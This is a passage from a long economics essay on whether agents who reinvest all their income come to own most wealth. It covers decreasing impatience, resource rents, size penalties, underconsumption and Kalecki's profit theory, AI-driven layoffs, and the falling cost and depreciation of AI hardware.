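The best-known way to avoid Becker's result is to assume that patience falls as wealth rises. Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, use preferences under which a household that expects a better future puts less weight on it. Andolfatto and Redekop explain that when two households have identical preferences of this kind but different wealth, the poorer one saves and the richer one spends down its capital until they are equally wealthy.

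Suppose one family's discount rate is 1% plus one percentage point for every $100,000 it consumes a year, and another's is 2% plus the same increment. Both earn $50,000 a year in wages, and the return on capital is 4%. The first family settles at $300,000 of consumption a year and the second at $200,000, because their discount rates equal 4% at those levels. To cover the consumption that their wages don't, they hold $6.25 million and $3.75 million in capital. The more patient family is richer, but it has no reason to keep widening the gap.

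It is doubtful that people are like this. Epstein defends the assumption partly because models can become unstable without it, and partly because introspection suggests that a person who expects to consume more later may well care more about consuming now. He also shows that it corresponds to disliking a life in which good periods cluster together and bad periods do too. But he concedes that its empirical validity had yet to be investigated. The abstract of *On Decreasing Impatience* calls it an "empirically-unjustified assumption", though one that makes models easier to handle.

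The escape also fails if even one agent never starts to consume and does not become less patient as it gets richer. This pure reinvestor would keep pushing the return down. In the example, even with wages unchanged, the second family would have sold everything by the time the return reached 2.5%, and the first by the time it reached 1.5%, because neither would discount the future at so low a rate while consuming more than its wages.

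A taste for wealth itself protects ordinary owners better. In Suen's model, people value owning capital as well as consuming, perhaps because ownership brings status, so each family keeps capital even when the return is below its discount rate. More patient families still own more, and with realistic settings the model produces wealth inequality close to that of the United States. A stronger taste for wealth reduces inequality.

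This holds even if the return falls to zero. With logarithmic preferences, a family's wealth, measured in years of consumption, is inversely proportional to the difference between its discount rate and the return. If a family with a 4% discount rate holds five years' consumption when the return is 2%, it would still hold two and a half years' consumption when the return is zero. A pure reinvestor could then own most of the capital, but not all of it.

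Suen also cites Gerhard Sorger, who showed in 2002 that Becker's conclusion need not hold when households know that their own saving moves the interest rate. When a patient family that owns most of the capital adds more, it lowers the return on all the capital it owns. It may therefore stop early, leaving the return high enough for a less patient family to keep some capital. A pure reinvestor would not stop early, at least if it buys more capital whenever it has income.

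Public policy can have a similar effect. In the model where people keep entering the economy with no wealth, Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from a state where the most patient own everything to one where others own some capital too. Their proof covers economies in which capital and labour are substitutes, the case that advanced AI makes more relevant.

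### Land, sunlight and minerals

Even if machines could do all the work, production would still need some inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land and mineral deposits. Economists call these inputs fixed factors and the income from them rent. As machines multiply, more of them share each acre or deposit, so its rent rises and the return on machines falls.

How far this goes depends on how easily machines can substitute for the fixed factor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when the two inputs complement each other and above 1 when one can readily replace the other. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, use a standard production function in which

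resource share / (1 − resource share) = constant × (resources / other inputs)^ρ

Here ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity, not the discount rate. If resources start with 5% of income and their quantity never changes, the formula gives these shares as capital and labour grow:

| Elasticity of substitution | Resource share after 10-fold growth | After 100-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
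| 2 | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Eden and Kuruc find that natural resources account for less than 5% of world income, and that this share has had no trend over the past half century. They count subsoil energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not urban land. Over the same period, world population doubled, and capital and labour grew much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. That the share stayed constant despite this change suggests an elasticity of substitution close to 1. Kuruc (2026), in *Low Fertility and Population Decline*, similarly describes natural-resource constraints on living standards as limited and declining.

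This is good evidence about economies like today's. Eden and Kuruc asked whether a somewhat larger human population would be richer per person, partly because that question did not require predictions about economies far outside historical experience. A 100-fold increase in machines would be far outside it. The constant share might also result from inventions that made each acre and barrel produce more, which would hide an elasticity below 1.

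This difference strongly affects how far a reinvestor can pull ahead. Imagine a fully automated economy with no further inventions, in which machines initially earn 40% a year before depreciation and lose 10% to it, for a net return of 30%. Resources initially receive 5% of income, and their owners neither sell them nor buy machines. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is 1, a tenfold increase in machines lowers the return before depreciation by only about 11%, and accumulation continues until there are about a trillion times as many machines as at the start. If the elasticity is 0.5, accumulation stops at 21 times the initial number. Suppose two owners start with half the machines each, and one reinvests all of their net returns while the other reinvests 80%. The full reinvestor ends up with more than 99% of the machines if the elasticity is 1, but about 66%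 if it is 0.5.

Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, then presumably rise to 100% if technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Land is not scarce yet. They point out that the price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

### Buying up the fixed factor

Rising rents slow the accumulation of machines, but they protect low savers only if low savers own the fixed resources and keep them. A patient agent that can no longer earn much from new machines can buy land instead.

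Suppose an economy consists of farmland with a constant harvest, and two people own half the land each. One consumes nothing, and the other spends 5% of their wealth a year. Since only the spender eats, they must consume the whole harvest, which they do by eating their own crops and trading land for the reinvestor's. In the first year the reinvestor gains about 1.25% of the land. After 92 years the reinvestor owns 99% of it, even though the economy has not grown.

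The price of land keeps rising, from 40 years' harvest to 2,000, because the reinvestor will pay any price. The spender's remaining 1% of the land is worth as much as their half was at the start, and the spender still eats everything. The example shows that market selection can work without growth, but it needs willing sellers. A buyer who cared about the harvest would refuse to pay 2,000 years' worth of it, and the process would stop sooner.

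Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, reach a similar conclusion for resources that run out, such as oil. If people can own deposits privately, oil in the ground has to earn the same return as machines, or everyone would switch to the better investment. In this economy, only the most patient agents receive income from either in the long run. Owning the fixed factor therefore does not protect an impatient family, which will eventually sell its oil for the same reason it sells its machines.

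Public ownership has a different result. If a government holds the deposits, divides the income equally and lets people vote on how fast to extract, nobody can sell their share, so resource income stays spread out. The voter with median patience determines the rate of extraction. How much this protects low savers depends on the share of total income that comes from resources. At today's share, less than 5% of income would be protected, but if rents rose to 84% of income, most of it would be. A land tax could have some of the same effect.

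### How long high returns could last

Energy gives a rough idea of the physical limit to growth. The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts that people use. An economy would reach that limit in about 30 years if its energy use grew by 30% a year, or in about 300 years at 3%. Practical limits would come earlier, since nobody could cover the whole planet with solar panels, and heat would become a problem.

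If wealth grew in proportion to energy use, a pure reinvestor could multiply its fortune about 9,000 times. If it started with the same wealth as an 80% saver, it would then hold about 86% of their combined wealth. If it could grow to use the Sun's entire output, which is about 20 trillion times current human energy use, its share would exceed 99%. More efficient machines would raise these ceilings by producing more from each unit of energy. Faster growth would bring the economy to the ceilings sooner but wouldn't change the reinvestor's share at that point.

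Unlike limits set by fixed resources, shortages of chips or power stations delay growth and the growth gap without permanently capping either, because people can build more chip factories and power stations. A shortage can also make whoever already owns the scarce equipment richer. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states for the oil, not the local labour. A country rich in energy could therefore gain income for a while, although they add that foreigners own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's.

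### When only the large earn less

A penalty on size can permanently slow a reinvestor's growth without slowing its smaller rival's. Suppose an agent's return falls by a fixed proportion each time its wealth doubles. The pure reinvestor grows faster than the 80% saver until its return falls to 80% of the saver's. Both then grow at the same rate.

| Fall in return per doubling of wealth | Final wealth ratio | Reinvestor's final share |
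| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (for example, from 30% to 28.5%) | 20 | 95% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 20% | 2 | 67% |

Firms can face penalties like these for several reasons. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that organising one more activity inside a firm gets costlier as the firm grows, until it is cheaper to buy from someone else. A firm that already supplies most of its market has to cut its price to sell more. If it has funded its best projects first, the next one will earn less. Small new firms are an important source of economic growth, and Trammell and Patel note that such firms often grow rapidly by taking market share from established ones.

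But an owner can escape most of these limits by buying shares in many firms. If one firm grows so large that it is hard to manage, the owner can invest in another. The limits apply to the owner only when its fortune is so large compared with the whole market that few untouched investments remain. Its purchases then lower returns for everyone else too, and the problem is again economy-wide.

AI might also weaken the limits on firms. An AI manager could be copied to supervise many more projects, and each copy could keep track of what the others were doing, though the copies might share the same blind spots. Firms would still face saturated markets and a shortage of good projects.

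Evidence on large fortunes suggests that size raises returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns increased with an endowment's initial size. Trammell and Patel report that he attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. An adviser's fee or the cost of investigating a private company is a much smaller fraction of $10 billion than of $10 million.

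With an advantage of this kind, an established fortune that earns 10% and reinvests 80% of it outgrows a newcomer that earns 7.5% and reinvests everything. A large fortune that spends a fifth of its income needs a return only a quarter higher than the newcomer's to keep pace. If the pure reinvestor is larger, however, scale widens its lead.

For now, new founders interrupt this process. When a young company grows, much of the gain goes to its founders and early employees rather than to the richest existing investors. Trammell and Patel expect this source of turnover to disappear if the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own. AI could also help small savers by making it cheaper to pool their money and evaluate private firms. Trammell and Patel think this might narrow the difference in returns but doubt it would remove it.

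The endowment evidence has limits. Famous universities may have had useful connections as well as large funds, and some of their higher returns may have been payment for taking more risk or tying up money for longer. More importantly, even the largest endowment was tiny compared with world wealth, so its managers could buy into an unusually good investment without changing the price much. Someone who owned a tenth of the world's capital could not do that, and their average return would have to be much closer to everyone else's.

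## Whether investment needs consumers

Returns can also fall because firms run out of customers. A bakery earns money because people buy bread, and an oven maker earns money because bakeries expect to sell bread. If everyone reinvested all their income, nobody would buy bread, and there would seem to be no reason to buy another oven. On this view, pure reinvestors could never replace consumers, because doing so would destroy their own profits.

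This objection is partly correct, because a rush to save can cause a slump. But growth might need consumers in general without rewarding any particular person for consuming.

### Machines that build machines

The English economist John Hobson argued in 1889 that too much saving leaves goods unsold and workers unemployed. Thomas points out in *Hobson on Underconsumption* that this argument relies on the unstated assumption that investment depends on consumer demand. Without that assumption, higher investment could make up for lower consumption.

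From 1894 onwards, the Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that total consumption could shrink while total demand for goods grew, provided investors ordered machines in the right proportions. Workers in such an economy would make their own food and more machines, then do the same on a larger scale the next year. He blamed crises on mistaken proportions, such as too many looms for the available yarn.

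An example shows that his arithmetic works. Suppose an economy has 1,000 machines and needs no workers. Each year, a machine can either make consumer goods or build 0.4 of a new machine, and a tenth of all machines wear out. In the first year, 150 machines make consumer goods and the other 850 build machines, so the stock grows by 24%. If the number making consumer goods falls by 5% a year, the economy has about 11,500 machines after ten years, although consumption has fallen by 40%. The machine builders never lack customers, because they sell to each other, and growth approaches 30% a year, the rate the economy would reach with no consumption.

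Rosa Luxemburg ridiculed this kind of proof in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She wrote that Tugan-Baranovsky had only copied Karl Marx's tables of an expanding economy with different numbers, and that such growth could continue until the ink and paper ran out. Tugan-Baranovsky also cited the rapid growth of mining and machinery in industrial countries. Luxemburg replied that any society makes more machines relative to consumer goods as its labour becomes more productive, so the trend does not show that consumption has stopped mattering. She quoted the Marxist Karl Kautsky, who observed that hundreds of firms, including railway and engine builders, may contribute to a single shirt. An old industrial country can therefore specialise in equipment even though demand for that equipment depends on consumer goods made and sold elsewhere.

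In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that an economy can physically keep growing when nobody consumes more than production requires. His model is a list of processes, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others a period later. Workers' food is an input, like fuel, and owners reinvest everything else. Von Neumann looked for the mix of goods that could grow fastest while keeping the same proportions. If the best mix yields 1.3 times as much of every good, the economy can grow by 30% per period indefinitely, and the interest rate is also 30%.

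The model assumes constant returns to scale and unlimited natural resources, so a shortage of land or minerals could still stop this growth, but a lack of consumers could not. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains that Michio Morishima extended the model in 1960 to include consumption by capitalists. If workers spend all their wages, the growth rate is the return multiplied by the fraction of profits that capitalists reinvest (g = s·r), so growth is slower when capitalists consume more.

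### Who places the next order

Von Neumann's model shows what an economy could do if its owners kept investing, but not why they would. In a 1967 paper on this dispute, reprinted in his collected essays, Kalecki (1971) thought that Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what may happen with what does happen, and that Luxemburg had wrongly imagined capitalists deciding together whether to invest. Capitalists do many things as a class, Kalecki wrote, but "they certainly do not invest as a class". If they did, they could agree to keep buying each other's machines indefinitely.

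Each firm instead has to guess whether it will find buyers. Kalecki's theory of profits shows what happens when many firms guess pessimistically. In a closed economy with no government, where workers spend all their wages,

profits = investment + capitalists' consumption

Capitalists can decide how much to spend, but not how much to earn, so their spending determines their profits. If they invest $300 billion and consume nothing, they earn $300 billion between them. If they all lose confidence and invest $200 billion, they earn $200 billion, which seems to confirm their pessimism.

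In Kalecki's example, the capital stock grows by 4% a year and another 3% wears out, so firms must invest 7% of the stock each year. If they invest only 6%, investment falls by a seventh. Profits, capitalists' consumption and then wages fall in the same proportion, and factories stand partly idle. Firms then think even 6% is too much and cut their orders again. Kalecki saw no reason why growth should automatically return to 4%. New inventions could restart growth by giving firms that invest now an advantage over those that invested earlier, but that growth might not be enough to keep all factories busy.

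John Maynard Keynes independently reached the same basic conclusion. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes their shared insight as the discovery that firms' investment decisions, not household saving, control accumulation. If a household saves more and neither it nor a borrower spends the savings on new equipment, someone else's sales fall. Buying existing shares isn't enough, because it only passes the money to the seller. A person who buys only existing shares can therefore count as a pure reinvestor without adding any demand for machines.

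Luxemburg believed that capitalism could escape this problem only by selling to outsiders, such as peasants and colonies. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) describes her theory as one of too little investment rather than too little consumption. Kalecki accepted that outside markets help, but only when exports exceed imports, because money spent on imports doesn't buy domestic goods. In his fuller equation, an export surplus and a government budget deficit both add to profits, while workers' saving reduces them.

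So investment needs buyers, but the buyers don't have to be consumers. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) describes how the problem would disappear if capitalists made a tacit pact to invest whatever they did not consume. A single owner of every firm would not need a pact, and a few very large owners might keep one more easily than millions of small owners would. An economy could therefore be less prone to this kind of slump after wealth concentration has transformed it.

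### Too much capital

An economy can also invest too much without a slump. More machines produce more goods, but they also require more spending on replacements, and a growing workforce needs still more machines to keep the same number per worker. Along a path of steady growth,

consumption per worker = output per worker − (depreciation rate + growth rate) × capital per worker

The consumption per person that an economy can sustain is highest when the return on capital, after depreciation, equals the economy's growth rate. Edmund Phelps called this condition the golden rule in 1961. If the return stays below the growth rate, the economy is dynamically inefficient, meaning everyone could consume more now and at every later date by saving less.

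For example, suppose that capital receives a third of output, wears out at 5% a year, and the economy grows at 3%. If people save half of output, the return on capital is only about 0.3%. Cutting saving to a third of output would raise consumption by a third immediately and by 9% in the long run.

Here a pure reinvestor, who lives off capital alone and reinvests everything, falls behind. Their wealth grows by 0.3% a year while total wealth grows by 3%, so their share halves every 26 years. Total wealth grows faster because workers keep adding savings from their wages.

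This reversal disappears if there are no wages and all income comes from capital. Total wealth then cannot grow faster than the return on capital, r, because nobody can reinvest more than all of their income. In an AK economy where everyone reinvests everything, wealth grows at r, and anyone who began to consume would see their wealth grow more slowly than everyone else's. Such an economy is wasteful, since it builds machines forever and nobody enjoys what they could make, but the waste does not increase consumers' share of wealth.

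### Who gains when a consumer spends

A consumer's spending supports the profits of every firm, including those that pure reinvestors own. Suppose a consumer and a reinvestor each own half of every firm, and the consumer spends an extra $30 million on consumption while factories have spare capacity. By Kalecki's equation, total profits rise by $30 million. Each owner receives $15 million, which leaves the consumer $15 million poorer and the reinvestor $15 million richer.

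If the consumer stops spending and leaves the money in a bank that doesn't lend it, profits fall by $30 million. Each owner loses half of that, but the former consumer still has the $30 million and is better off, even though the economy is worse off.

Weak demand can still slow the takeover. If a long slump lowers the return from 30% to 10%, the growth gap between a pure reinvestor and a consumer who reinvests 80% of their income falls from six points to two. The reinvestor's share of their combined wealth then takes 230 years instead of 77 to rise from 50% to 99%. If the consumer instead spends a fixed fraction of wealth, the gap does not shrink. And if firms make losses, a consumer who keeps spending loses wealth faster than the reinvestor.

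Some spending comes back to the spender. Someone who owns 90% of the firms that profit from their spending recovers 90 cents of each dollar. A sole owner recovers the whole dollar, but only breaks even unless the spending encourages other people to spend more and enough of that money also reaches the owner. Buying a machine from their own factory would bring the owner similar profits and leave them with a machine. Consumption is the better choice only if another machine would be worthless.

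Reinvestors whose firms sell mainly to consumers are in a weaker position. If consumers' wealth and spending grow by 24% a year, a supermarket chain that has captured the whole market cannot keep growing by 30%, so its owner's wealth would grow only as fast as its customers' wealth. The owner could avoid this limit by investing new profits in machine making, although the existing shops might lose value. Over time, the limit would favour reinvestors who sell to other reinvestors.

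Slumps can also ruin the people who have invested most, particularly if they have borrowed. A reinvestor with $100 million who borrows another $100 million can buy $200 million of machines. If the machines lose half their value, the reinvestor has nothing left, while an owner without debts loses only half. This danger favours low debt and cash reserves, and a pure reinvestor can have both. A cautious reinvestor may even gain the most from a slump, by buying bankrupt rivals' machines cheaply.

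### Layoffs as a demand problem

Several recent models address whether automation could take income from workers faster than new spending replaces it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an industry of identical firms that each decide how many tasks to automate. Every automated task displaces a worker, and displaced workers spend less on the industry's products. Because firms share the market equally, a firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

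With one of their sets of assumptions, a worker costs $100 and an AI replacement costs $30, so automation saves $70 per task. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each displaced worker therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35. Integration costs rise from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. The firms' choices follow from

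share automated by each firm = (saving per task − lost sales per task / number of firms) / cost slope

Here the cost slope is the $100 rise in integration costs from the easiest task to the hardest. With seven firms, each bears $5 of the $35 loss and automates 65% of its tasks, though their combined profits would be highest at 35%. Compared with no automation, profits rise by about $6 per original worker if all firms automate 35% of tasks, but by less than $2 if they automate 65%. With very many firms, the gain disappears.

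This model does not support the idea that a firm gains by holding back from automation. A firm that keeps its workers still bears its share of the sales lost through its rivals' layoffs, and it gives up the savings from automating. Agreements to hold back are also unstable, because each firm earns more by breaking them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise spending without changing the incentive to automate, whereas a tax on each automated task could correct that incentive.

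The size of the problem depends on what owners do with their profits. In the basic model, they spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent at least half of their profits on these products, the problem would disappear in the example above. The same should be true if they spent them on machines made by the industry, as Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, but the model covers only one period and doesn't include capital accumulation. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little, because each would receive only part of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this usually happens, since displaced workers have historically suffered large and lasting losses of income.

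*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds a feedback loop in which lower wages reduce sales, which reduces profit margins and pushes firms to adopt AI faster. High-paid workers account for much of consumer spending and also hold the jobs most exposed to AI, so demand could fall more than the number of layoffs suggests.

Two other models suggest that a collapse is not inevitable. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income falls as AI spreads and then settles at about 40% if no new kinds of work appear, or about 60% if new tasks roughly balance the automated ones. The economy with more labour income ends up with less capital and somewhat lower output, because its households save less. Underconsumption theory predicts the opposite, although the model assumes that new tasks are as productive as the ones they replace.

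Automation could make people poorer even if firms never lacked customers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two scenarios for an economy in which prices adjust and all goods find buyers. In the pessimistic one, automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock. It displaces low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to become skilled, and makes old equipment obsolete so quickly that annual depreciation rises from 6% to roughly 18%. The resulting profits go to few households. In the other scenario, which has higher productivity, slower obsolescence and broader ownership, automation raises both consumption and capital. Bayraktar's comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two.

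### When automation can pay for itself

Hobson and his successors worried about too much saving, but an automating economy could also have too little. Machines cost money, and some of that money comes from workers' savings, which shrink if automation reduces wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without those savings. Their October 2026 model includes "artificial labour", which does workers' tasks but which investors can own and accumulate like other capital. The economy reaches "breakaway" when

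savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ cost of maintaining and extending automation

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which $35 billion goes to owners of ordinary capital, $25 billion to owners of artificial labour and $40 billion to workers. If the owners save 40% of their income, they provide $24 billion for investment. If continued automation costs $30 billion, workers must supply the other $6 billion by saving 15% of their wages. The owners could fund all of it themselves by raising their saving rate to 50%. If they reinvested all their income, they would provide $60 billion, twice what the automation costs.

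Breakaway may come well before full automation. Even when replacing more human work reduces output, it can bring breakaway closer, because it moves income from workers to owners of artificial labour, whose savings count towards the condition for breakaway. But breakaway may not last, because the cost of automating further tasks may rise faster than the owners' savings.

Adding artificial labour does not necessarily make workers poorer. With human skills and the set of automated tasks held fixed, it raises total labour income if it is a poor enough substitute for human labour. In Edhan and Hellman's model, this means an elasticity of substitution below one divided by capital's share of income, or about 2.9 in the example. Above that threshold, labour income falls. As automation nears completion, total labour income can fall towards zero even while pay rises in the few remaining human jobs.

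Edhan and Hellman also let investors choose how much to rely on workers' savings, which may cost more to use than the investors' own. If investors expect wages to fall, they may start relying on workers' savings less while those savings are still worth more than they cost.

These results cover how investment is financed, but not whether firms can sell the output. Edhan and Hellman assume that firms pay every input according to what it adds to output, and that savings are available to invest, so a Kalecki slump cannot happen. An economy could therefore pass their test and still stall because nobody expected to sell what new machines would produce. But if demand held up, breakaway would remove one of the remaining reasons for accumulators to need anyone else's income.

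### Forecasts of a collapse and the evidence so far

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026, as an example of the view that layoffs and falling demand could feed on each other with no natural brake. They mention early signs, including the payments company Block's decision to cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, but acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the scale their theory requires. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that profits will fall in industries with many competing firms while those firms lay off large numbers of workers, whereas ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits.

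Labour's share of US income has fallen since about 2000, yet the economy has grown for most of that time, so a smaller labour share does not by itself make demand collapse. But the decline was gradual and began long before today's AI, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a sudden wave of layoffs.

Optimists can point out that investment and spending by those who still have income have so far made up for labour's smaller share. Pessimists can reply that much of this investment depends on the sales firms expect later, and that Kalecki's slump begins when those expectations change. Even if the pessimists are right, people who enter the slump with cash and little debt are the most likely to gain wealth share, whether or not they have been consuming.

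## Obsolescence and the gains from waiting

Holding cash can pay off even without a slump, because machines keep getting better and cheaper. In 1999, for example, someone who put off buying a computer for 18 months could expect one twice as fast for the same money. An agent that immediately spends all its income on equipment keeps buying assets that are about to lose value.

### When a machine is worth buying

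Suppose an investor can buy a machine today or in a year's time. Buying today brings in a year's earnings. Waiting brings in a year's interest, avoids a year of wear, and lets the investor pay next year's price. Buying today is therefore better only if

earnings / price ≥ interest rate + physical wear + expected fall in price

with every term measured per year. Economists call the right-hand side the user cost of capital. (For large price falls the exact threshold is slightly lower, because a worn machine has less value left to lose.)

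Suppose a server costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and wear is 5% a year. If the price of new servers is stable, the server needs to earn $10,000 in its first year. If the price is falling by 40% a year, the server needs to earn about $50,000.

The return r in the growth equation is already net of wear and loss of value, so the condition is that r be at least the interest rate. Obsolescence lowers r even if the machine works as well as it did when new. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) attributes most depreciation in the AI industry to competitors' progress. Owners cannot prevent that depreciation by maintaining their equipment.

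### Computations that finish sooner if they start later

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues work out when a delay saves time. They consider a researcher with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one long calculation on it. They assume that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law.

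Suppose the calculation would take T years on today's computer, and speed grows at a continuous rate a. If the researcher waits D years before buying, the total time is

D + T·e^(−aD)

Each extra day of waiting adds a day of delay and takes aT·e^(−aD) days off the running time. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

D = ln(aT)/a

Waiting helps only if T, the time the calculation would take on a current computer, is greater than 1/a, where a is the growth rate of computer speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, a is about 0.46 per year and 1/a is about 26 months. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts now. A longer one finishes soonest if the researcher waits until a new computer could do it in 26 months. For a 41-month calculation, that means waiting a year and finishing about three months sooner. For a ten-year calculation, it means waiting three years and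 four months and finishing five and a half years from now.

The rule assumes that the researcher cannot switch computers partway through. Someone who rents computers and can switch to a faster one every month never saves time by waiting, although they may save money. The rule also assumes that the calculation is worth nothing until it is finished. The purchase condition is a better test for a data centre, which earns money from its first day. The gain from waiting also shrinks as progress slows, and *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule, adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

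### How fast AI is getting cheaper

AI prices have fallen much faster than Moore's law would suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

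Progress is slower by two other measures. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years, and each processes roughly five times as much as the last. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that list prices for AI models of constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The table applies the waiting rule to each rate, assuming a fixed budget and no chance to switch partway.

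| Measure | Rate of improvement | Wait if the job would take longer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's law | 2-fold every 18 months | 26 months |
| Nvidia chip generations | 5-fold every two years | 15 months |
| List prices at constant quality | 40% fall a year | 24 months |
| Cost of a benchmark score, average | 13-fold a year | 4.7 months |
| The same, when first reached | 75-fold a year | 2.8 months |
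| The same, two years later | 4.7-fold a year | 7.8 months |

The 13-fold figure measures the fall in the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The figure does not measure the average price that people pay for AI, or the price of chips. Better models account for part of the fall, and an old chip can often run a new model, so its owner benefits too.

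Progress is also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of one mathematics benchmark barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Zhu finds that half of the total fall in list prices came in two months, when new models went on sale, and that prices did not fall from January to July 2026. The best time to commit is therefore probably just after a major release, which a formula with a smooth growth rate cannot show.

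Zhu's data do not show that the cost of completing a whole task has fallen. But they cannot refute Epoch's estimate for the cheapest options, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it. Zhu's index tracks the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch tracks the cheapest one that is good enough.

### Ships that overtake each other

The same problem arises for interstellar travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considers a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. A faster ship that leaves later may overtake an earlier one and settle the destination first. If every crew expects this, nobody leaves. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap.

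There is nevertheless a best time to leave. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), Kennedy puts it about 635 years from now if growth continues at 1.4% a year. The journey would then take 145 years, which is close to 1/a if the speed of ships grows half as fast, at 0.7% a year. On those figures, a ship that left today would take about 12,000 years.

Kennedy did not think travellers should wait for a breakthrough. In a passage quoted by the blog Centauri Dreams, he argued that the growth rate sums up progress in many fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change it much. The speed of light also limits the gains from waiting. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) accounts for this limit and considers light-driven sails that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. By the simple rule, delaying a 20-year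 trip helps only if speeds are still growing by more than 5% a year, which becomes impossible as ships approach the speed of light.

### Waiting for information

An investor may also gain by waiting to find out whether an investment is good. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed projects that an investor can postpone but cannot undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the idea standard. The right to invest later resembles a financial option, and investing now uses it up.

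Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and has no resale value. It will earn either $18 million or $6 million a year forever, with equal probability, and the owner will find out which in a year. At a 10% interest rate, those incomes are worth $180 million and $60 million. Building now therefore has an expected profit of $20 million.

Waiting lets the owner build only if the news is good. That gives a 50% chance of an $80 million profit a year from now, worth about $36 million today. Waiting is better, even though building now is profitable. If the data centre were certain to earn the average of $12 million a year, waiting would only delay a $20 million profit and reduce its value to about $18 million.

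McDonald and Siegel found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until a project is worth about twice what it costs. The rule matters less for assets that are easy to resell. AI chips are easier to resell than buildings or power lines, but their resale price is likely to be lowest when demand for computing is weak and owners most want to sell.

### How quickly AI chips lose value

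Albrecht assumes that cutting-edge AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. For comparison, *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports resale prices for two Nvidia chips. The V100 fell from $10,000 in May 2018 to $60 in March 2026, an average of 48% a year. The A100 fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900, an average of 27% a year.

Cao and colleagues fit curves to these prices and conclude that chips lose value faster as they age. The evidence for this is thin, because the data begin only three or four years after release. Their curve also implies a price of about $700 for a V100 in May 2024, when they were buying V100s for $215.

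They used 128 of these chips to build a computer for running language models. It would now cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the old chips produce about 0.07 tokens (word fragments) a second for each dollar spent on the complete system, and the new ones about 0.06. The old chips use far more electricity, so they are a better value only where electricity is cheap.

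Investors began arguing about chip lifetimes in late 2025, because the assumed lifetime affects reported profits. A company that buys a $30,000 chip deducts $5,000 a year from its profits if it spreads the cost over six years, and $10,000 a year if it spreads the cost over three. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. If Burry is right, these companies' profits and their return r are lower than they appear.

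Companies disagree about chip lifetimes. The National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own. Nvidia defended lifetimes of four to six years. *On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud service kept several older Nvidia chips running for seven to nine years after their launch. Ornn attributes the chips' loss of value to new technology rather than breakdowns.

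A chip that works for eight years can still lose most of its value in four. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices will not support lifetimes of five or six years. A newer chip would do more computation with the power and cooling that an old one uses. Most of the companies equipped to buy used chips also have too many of their own.

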